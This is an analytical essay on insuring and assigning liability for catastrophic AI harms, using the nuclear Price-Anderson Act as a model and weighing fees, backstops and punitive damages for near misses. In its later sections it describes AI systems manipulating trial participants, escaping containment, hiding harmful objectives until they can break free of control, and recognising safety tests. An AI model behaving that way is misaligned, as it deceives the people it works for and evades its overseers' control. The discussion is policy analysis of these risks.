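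Utilities and reactor makers didn't want to risk unlimited damages. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base a price on, and offered only $60 million of cover for each plant. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause about $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added a government promise of up to $500 million and limited total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from reactor owners, and by 1982 there were enough reactors for owners and insurers to cover the whole $560 million.

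### The rules today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out the current amounts. Each site must have $500 million of private liability insurance, which costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of 95 reactors must pay up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are retrospective, so owners pay nothing into the fund until an accident happens. If the damage looks likely to exceed the insurance and these payments combined, owners must pay another 5%.

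The total, about $16.3 billion, is also the limit on the industry's liability for the accident. If damages exceed that limit, Congress must decide whether to provide more money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the Act sets out a procedure for that decision but doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The Act also channels liability to the reactor's owner, whose cover pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, known in law as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, much as some now exclude AI. But victims of a nuclear accident can claim from a special fund, whereas an AI exclusion may leave victims with nothing.

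In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for newly licensed reactors by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Existing reactors keep their cover for as long as they operate.

### A $30 billion accident

Suppose an accident at a site with one reactor causes $30 billion of damage to the public.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Damage still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's insurance | A pool of private insurers | $0.5 billion | $29.5 billion |
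| Retrospective payments | The owners of 95 reactors, $158 million for each | $15.0 billion | $14.5 billion |
| The extra 5% | The same owners, $7.9 million for each | $0.8 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Above the cap | Taxpayers, if Congress agrees | Up to $13.7 billion | Whatever Congress doesn't pay |

Victims could wait years for much of the money. Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or about $2.3 billion a year for all reactors, so paying in full would take them nearly seven years. A federal court would also have to approve a plan for who gets paid first once payouts passed 15% of the fund.

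The fund depends on the owners still having money when an accident happens. Some reactors belong to limited liability companies, whose parent companies normally don't have to pay their debts. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's auditors, examined the insurance rules for these owners.

An accident could also be much worse than the one in the table. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because every owner would have to pay once for each damaged reactor. Congress would have to consider the remaining damage of more than $42 billion.

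### What the scheme has paid, and what it is worth to owners

The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power happened in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. Some families did, returning a total of several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action by local residents. The last case ended in 2003.

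Claims and legal costs from the Three Mile Island accident came to about $71 million, roughly half of the site's $140 million of insurance. No accident since 1957 has produced claims above the first layer of cover, so it is untested whether owners would make the retrospective payments on time. The regulator decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the automatic loss of defences has never applied to a power reactor either.

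The cap can be valuable to owners even if no accident causes enough damage to reach it. Without it, they would have to buy far more insurance or risk paying far larger damages. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated that this benefit was worth $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982. They inferred the risk of smaller accidents from insurers' prices for the first $160 million of cover, and used the regulator's estimate for the probability of the worst accident. They then fitted a log-logistic distribution to describe the probability of losses of every size.

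In a comment, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and so overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting for this would reduce the estimate to between $6 million and $15 million.

Estimates of how much a liability cap saves reactor owners differ widely because insurers' prices for small accidents are little help in estimating the risk of huge ones. If each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $10 billion accident, a cap of $560 million saves its owner an average of $9.4 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the saving is only $94,000. A few decades without such an accident aren't enough to show which figure is closer to the truth.

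Economists also disagree about whether to call this benefit a subsidy. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that there had been "no direct subsidy", because the government had not paid for any accidents. There could still be an indirect subsidy, since a promise to limit someone's losses has value before anyone uses it.

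### More money for victims, less at stake for the owner

Supporters of the Act say that it gives victims a reliable source of compensation, while critics say that it protects owners from the cost of their worst accidents. Both can be right. Suppose a company with $5 billion of assets owns the reactor in the $30 billion accident. Without the Act, but with the same $500 million of insurance, the victims would receive at most $5.5 billion. Under the Act they would receive $16.3 billion, of which the company would pay only $166 million.

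This greatly reduces the company's reason to prevent the accident. If the chance of the accident were 1 in 10,000 a year and a precaution would halve it, the precaution would save the public an average of $1.5 million a year. The company would save $250,000 of that under ordinary liability, but only about $8,300 under the Act. The other owners would save about $780,000 between them, so they have a good reason to make the company take the precaution.

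Reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to review one another's plants, using experts from each company. Their mutual property insurer requires its members to join. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then shared the warnings with the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover, also sends specialist engineers to inspect plants.

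It is unclear how much of this monitoring resulted from the Act. INPO appeared 22 years after the Act but only nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, which suggests that the accident did more to bring it about. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of INPO's advisory board, attributes it to the fear that one company's poor performance would destroy public confidence in all of them. Owners would have had that fear even without a shared insurance fund.

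Owners also have a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, because it destroys their reactor. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid the operator $300 million for property damage, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, over four times what they paid for the public's claims. A liability cap weakens safety less in an industry where accidents are so expensive for the company that causes them.

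Legal Planet (2016) makes a different criticism, that Congress designed the Act to help a new industry and never repealed it. The latest extension will keep the Act in force more than 100 years after it was passed.

### A limit for AI developers

In 2024, before joining AIUC, Trout proposed a similar scheme for the developers of the most advanced AI models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the use of a particular weapon. Developers' liability to third parties would be strict and limited, and they would have to insure against it. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from its customers or suppliers.

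A legal limit on liability could make developers pay more. Bankruptcy already limits the liability of the previous section's developer to its $10 billion of assets, so a legal limit of $100 billion, with the money guaranteed, would expose it to ten times as much. Trout thinks the limit should be well above what developers could pay on their own, but doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make them more careful, as it might only lead them to do less.

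The money would be hard to find. Trout later estimated that commercial insurers could provide at most $20 billion. If five developers covered the other $80 billion with retrospective payments, each would owe $16 billion, about a hundred times what the owner of a reactor owes. The developer responsible could already be bankrupt, in which case the other four would owe $20 billion each. They would also have to raise the money just as the disaster was frightening away their customers and investors.

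Exclusive liability simplifies claims and prevents several insurers from paying for the same disaster, but it also protects customers who cause harm. Suppose an electricity company turns off a model's safeguards and lets it control part of the grid. If only the developer is liable to the households that lose power, the electricity company has less reason to keep the safeguards on. Trout relies on research finding that users can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous. This supports putting most of the liability on developers, but not necessarily all of it, because customers still decide what the system can control.

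### The government as insurer of last resort

For losses too large for private insurers, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes compulsory government cover. Governments tend to rescue important industries and help disaster victims anyway, he argues, so they might as well charge for the risk in advance. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A government agency describes possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
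2. Experts, including those at AI companies, estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause each disaster.
3. A developer that wants to train a model above a set size pays a fee based on those estimates.
4. If a disaster happens, the government pays the damages.

If the experts put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $500 million. A developer that convinced them it had halved the risk would save $250 million, so it would have reason to spend up to that much on reducing the risk. The old fees for the government's nuclear cover gave owners no such incentive. The regulator set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so a careful owner paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size.

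AI companies would have a motive to understate the risk. Trout would therefore disregard each company's own estimate when setting its fee, and would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. People usually expect their own view to be more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer has the best chance of a reward.

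The method can encourage experts to reveal what they believe, but those beliefs may be wrong. If a model has a dangerous objective that nobody suspects, honest answers will still produce a low fee. A developer could also lower its fee by impressing the experts without making its model any safer. Trout himself calls for more tests of the method.

He would use the fees to help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more to projects with many backers. A project's total funding is calculated by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the result. If one developer gives a project $5 million, the government adds nothing. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, including $20 million from the government. This would encourage developers to support research that helps them all, although they could abuse it by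 agreeing to back one another's projects.

A developer would pay the fee before any harm occurred, so the incentive wouldn't depend on a victim's ability to prove a claim. Trout acknowledges that in this respect the scheme is closer to a tax than to a guarantee. He also accepts that no government could pay compensation after human extinction.

Trout recommends an expiry date so that the programme doesn't outlast its usefulness, and cites the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent. But Congress has extended the Act's authority to cover new reactors every time that authority has come up for long-term renewal, so an expiry date may be a weak safeguard.

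### Calls for a federal backstop in 2026

A backstop is a promise to pay losses above what private insurers will cover. In October 2026, Hindustan Times reported that some unnamed industry officials wanted the US government to provide one for AI liability.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, recommends in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that Congress prepare a layered backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for catastrophic losses that strike many policyholders at once. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents first and would then introduce the backstop in stages, because setting its terms now, without data on losses, would mean acting "in the dark".

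CSIS also responds to two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. If they are right, CSIS argues, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. The nuclear estimates show that this is too optimistic. Taxpayers have not paid for an accident above the Price-Anderson cap, yet the cap has been worth millions of dollars a year to reactor owners and has reduced their incentive to take care. A free AI backstop could likewise subsidize developers and reduce their incentive to take care, even if it never paid a claim.

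*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose 37 contributors include people from AIUC, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, is also open to government backstops. But CSIS reports that the paper criticises the best-known recent example, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, for working in practice as a subsidy. The Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, made the government share insurers' losses from terrorism. AI Frontiers suggests copying a less controversial part of the terrorism programme, the requirement that insurers estimate each year what they would lose in hypothetical attacks.

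Others want the backstop to come with much stricter controls. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, calls for financial backstops along with licensing and independent safety evaluation, and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI should not sell shares to the public until all of these exist. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, some people in government and the industry oppose any liability shield for developers because they think the threat of liability makes developers manage their risks. A backstop that charged fees according to risk would partly answer that objection, but a flat fee or free cover would not.

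### Reactors and models

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines and compares a meltdown with a takeover by misaligned AI. The two industries have some similarities. Only a few companies build the largest AI models, an accident at one could turn the public against all of them, and past claims do little to help insurers price the worst cases.

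Regulators know where every commercial reactor in the United States is, but anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* notes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms, and that nuclear plants are harder to hide than a model's files. A regulator could license the data centres where developers train their largest models, but someone who stole a finished model could run it elsewhere.

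A rule based on the size of a model would also be easy to get around. Nuclear law already has this problem, because only reactors of at least 100 megawatts must have $500 million of insurance and join the shared fund. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. It could produce 462 megawatts, but under the rules the Congressional Research Service described in 2025, it would need at most $74 million of insurance and owe no retrospective payments. An AI developer could train several models just below a threshold and make them work together.

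Nuclear accidents are also easier to recognise and model than harm from AI systems. Engineers can list the ways a reactor's cooling might fail, and instruments can measure the radiation that the reactor releases. Fukushima cost far more than the American fund could pay for one reactor, but the contamination fell mainly on one region. An AI system might cause harm through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a failure that nobody has thought of, and its copies might do so in many countries at once.

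Trout's trigger includes events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe, which would be hard to prove. Experts might disagree, for example, about whether the attack on Hugging Face was a near-catastrophe or a minor intrusion. The law could avoid this dispute by counting only actual damage above a fixed amount, but then developers would face no strict liability under the scheme for the near misses that reveal a danger early.

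The Price-Anderson trigger depends on the release of radiation and not on why the reactor failed. This is an advantage for AI because a comparable scheme could pay for damage without asking a court to identify a model's objective. Someone would still have to investigate the model to set the fee and prevent the next accident. INPO can send experienced operators from one plant to another, but AI companies may not want rivals' engineers to see their models. The Los Angeles Times contributor expects few companies to lend key staff and suggests hiring engineers who care about alignment instead.

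The payouts might also have to be far larger. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that AIUC and its partners considered a scenario with about $100 billion of direct losses, though they don't present it as a forecast. A fund the size of the nuclear one would pay 16% of that and leave Congress to deal with the remaining losses of nearly $84 billion.

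The nuclear liability scheme fits best where a few well-funded companies keep their AI models on their own computers, since a government can make them pay fees, admit inspectors and withdraw a dangerous model. It fits open-weight models badly. If a foreign developer published a model that later caused a disaster in the United States, Congress could declare the developer exclusively liable, but an American court might be unable to collect anything from it. Victims who could have sued the American company that ran the model would then be worse off than under ordinary law, unless the government paid them.

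## Losses after which nobody can claim

An AI disaster that killed everyone would cost its developer nothing in damages, because no victim, court or company would remain. Warranties, indemnities, liability and insurance all pay after the harm, so none of them gives a developer a financial reason to prevent such a disaster.

If proof is no obstacle, the earlier formula for a guarantee's expected cost becomes

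*p* × *s* × min(*L*, *A*),

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *s* the chance that claimants, courts and the payer all survive it, *L* the loss and *A* the payer's assets. The table applies this to a developer with $100 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of each disaster. It values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview with a law professor. The survival chances are invented.

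| Disaster | Loss | Chance that claimants, courts and payer survive | Average harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large cyberattack | $10 billion | 100% | $1 million | $1 million |
| A million deaths | $10 trillion | 90% | $1 billion | $9 million |
| 500 million deaths | $5,000 trillion | 10% | $500 billion | $1 million |
| Extinction | $80,000 trillion | 0% | $8 trillion | Nothing |

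The developer's limited assets cap the payment, and the survival term then reduces it as the harm grows, so the developer expects to pay less for 500 million deaths than for one million. More assets or insurance would raise the two middle payments, but the last would stay at zero.

### The developer's own life

If an AI system killed everyone, the people who run the company that built it would die too, which gives them a reason to take care that doesn't depend on a court. Weil doubts that this reason is enough. He imagines a company with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million a life, humanity's expected loss is $80 billion, which is more than the company's expected gain of $50 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For a company of that size, the expected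 loss in employees' lives is only $53,000.

Self-preservation works better when the danger is large and the people in charge believe in it. At a 10% chance of extinction, the same calculation gives $5.3 billion, still far below $50 billion. But the $10 million figure is based on how people value small risks, and few people would accept a one in ten chance of death for any salary.

A manager who thinks the danger is imaginary won't fear it, though. Weil's example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. A manager who expects competitors to build the same system may also think that stopping would make them little safer. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That estimate covers AI as a whole, so he could believe it and still think most of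 the danger would remain if Anthropic closed.

### A warning that promises nothing

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan adds that, according to the filing, people inside the company share this concern.

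A warranty would commit Anthropic to pay if its models turned out to be dangerous, whereas the warning in its filing creates no obligation and may even protect it from shareholder suits. The warning exists to protect investors, and the filing describes several of the dangers as events that "could adversely affect our business".

Anthropic doesn't pay for the risk of extinction through a lower share price either. As thezvi points out, the company's shares and bonds would "perform identically" if everyone died. Cash would do no better, so investors who fear extinction have no financial reason to pay less for the shares, though they would if they feared a disaster that bankrupted Anthropic but left them alive.

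### Damages for near misses

If nobody can collect after a catastrophe, a court might make the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes doing this through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. Its behaviour suggests that a similar system with more power could do much greater harm, and Weil would make the company responsible pay for that risk as well as for the injuries.

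Suppose that releasing the system created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If only one in a hundred such risks produces a case in which a victim can win compensation, the award must be a hundred times as large:

punitive damages = expected harm ÷ chance of a compensable case = $1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion.

Before release, the developer then expects to pay 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, as if it bore the whole risk itself. The 1% probability is invented, and nobody knows the real figure.

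A developer could also avoid the damages by preventing only the small failures. In the drug trial, a filter that blocked misleading messages would prevent the lawsuit without changing the objective that led to them. In comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which summarizes his proposal, Weil accepts that liability could have this effect. He would therefore reduce the award where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm does little to prevent the large one. This removes the extra incentive to install the filter, but the developer then pays little for the remaining risk.

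### Assets, proof and the Constitution

Few developers could pay $100 billion in damages. If a system had a 1% chance of causing that much harm, a developer with $10 billion would expect to pay only $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Insurance wouldn't cover the rest, since Weil believes that policies stop at about $10 billion, and Trout puts the limit at $20 billion.

According to Weil, punitive damages can cover harms up to the largest insurable loss multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. With Trout's figure of $20 billion for that loss, the limit is $20 trillion if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe and $200 billion if there are ten. The example has 100 near misses per catastrophe, so its limit is $2 trillion, a fifth of the $10 trillion loss.

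Extinction is much harder to cover. Even a one-in-a-million chance of it carries an expected harm of $80 billion. A developer with $100 billion would expect to pay $80 billion only if it had an 80% chance of facing a near-miss case and losing everything.

A jury would also have to decide how likely the catastrophe should have seemed when the developer released the system. The formula would give damages of $1 trillion if the jury accepted an estimate of 1 in 1,000 from the victims' expert, but $1 billion if it accepted an estimate of 1 in a million from the developer's expert. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula that would increase damages according to a checklist of danger signs, which would leave juries less discretion. Weil considers Hanson's formula arbitrary and points out that many of the signs are matters of degree.

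Weil thinks large errors by juries are tolerable as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award. But this holds only if developers can pay the highest awards. If half of juries would award $20 billion and half $180 billion, the average is $100 billion, but a developer with $100 billion would pay only $60 billion on average. Trout adds that a developer might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

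American law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil says there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Legislatures could change those rules, but they can't override the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the injured trial participants received $10 million in compensation, punitive damages of nine times that would be $90 million, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion the formula requires.

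The Supreme Court has sometimes taken into account harm that a defendant could have caused but didn't. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), however, it explained that this meant potential harm to the person suing. Almost none of the million people who might have died in the example are parties to the case.

### Paying before the loss

A fee that a developer pays in advance, such as the government fee Trout proposes, does not depend on anyone surviving to claim, because it is due before any disaster. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion.

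Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax but doubts that a similar tax would suit AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas one AI system may be much more dangerous than another of the same size. If officials could measure the danger before release, he argues, they could simply decide whether to allow the system. This objection is stronger against a tax on size alone than against a fee that draws on experts' estimates. But Trout's fee is due for each training run, before anyone can examine the finished model. Two developers that used the same methods would pay the same, even if only one of the runs produced a model with a harmful objective.

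Companies also pay insurance premiums in advance. Weil would require developers to insure against the worst harm that a regulator thinks a system could do, which would give a cautious insurer a say in whether the system is released. Compulsory insurance can't replace the fee, however. The insurer would charge for disasters that might lead to claims, but it has no financial reason to charge for extinction, because it would never have to pay.

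Catastrophe bonds would have the same weakness. Investors put up money, receive interest and lose the money if a specified disaster happens. Alphabet has used such bonds to insure against earthquakes. They make compensation more reliable because the money is collected before the disaster. But investors would want no extra interest for the risk of extinction, since they couldn't spend the money afterwards even if they got it back.

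A government could instead require a developer to deposit its own money, as some Texas drillers do. Suppose the developer deposits $10 billion before releasing a system and gets it back if nothing goes wrong. The developer would lose the deposit if humanity went extinct, but it would lose that money even if it had never deposited it. The deposit therefore gives the developer a reason to prevent extinction only if the developer can forfeit it after some earlier event, such as an agent's escape from a test environment. At 5% interest, leaving $10 billion on deposit would also cost the developer $500 million a year, but the cost would be the same for a safe system as for a dangerous one.

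### Preventing smaller disasters

Trout agrees that nobody can buy commercial insurance against extinction, but argues that insurance against smaller catastrophes could still make extinction less likely. If smaller catastrophes and extinction have the same causes, preventing one should help prevent the other. For example, better containment could stop a model from copying itself to outside servers, where it might commit cybercrimes, and could also stop a more capable model that might otherwise escape human control completely.

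The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support, because the stricter rules on alerts that OpenAI adopted afterwards could also help against a more dangerous group of agents.

But shared causes don't ensure that developers will spend enough. Suppose better containment costs $300 million and would save a developer $200 million in expected payments for smaller disasters. The developer won't buy it, even if it would also halve the chance of extinction. Weil's punitive damages would make the developer pay for part of the extinction risk when a smaller disaster occurs, which could make the containment worth buying.

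Trout would require leading developers to carry insurance for at least $2 billion of catastrophic losses, including those from biological weapons. After talking to insurers, he expects they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover at a price of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. This is one reason he wants the developers to form a mutual insurer. The mutual would have a reason to pay for containment if that reduced its claims, but it would still owe nothing beyond the policy limits.

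### A system that waits

The argument from shared causes fails for the kind of system Weil describes, which understands its situation and serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. Such a system causes no smaller disasters, so victims have nothing to sue over and engineers have no failures to learn from. Larger awards can't make up for this, because the chance of a compensable case is zero.

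Years of good behaviour would provide little reassurance that a model is not concealing a harmful objective. Suppose that 90 of 100 models are sound, nine have harmful objectives that cause visible trouble within a year, and one conceals a harmful objective. A model that gets through the year without trouble is one of the remaining 91, so the chance that it is concealing a harmful objective has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

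Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Nolan reports that the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes the filing's admission that models' possible awareness of tests is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Neither statement shows that any model is waiting for an opportunity. The attacks of 2026 show that some systems misbehave openly, but we can't tell from them how many others misbehave covertly.

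Near-miss damages could also come too late. Weil warns that if AI improved very quickly, courts might not resolve the first cases before developers had to decide whether to release far more dangerous systems. A legislature could announce the rules in advance, but developers would respond only if they expected near misses.

Weil and his critics disagree less about AI systems that could cause such losses than about others. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, but he accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do new drugs.

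A fee paid in advance can be charged without waiting for a near miss, but experts would still have to estimate the chance that a model with a perfect record will cause human extinction. The developer would pay nothing for that risk if they put the chance at zero, but an estimate of one in a million would make the fee $80 billion, which would amount to a ban for most developers.
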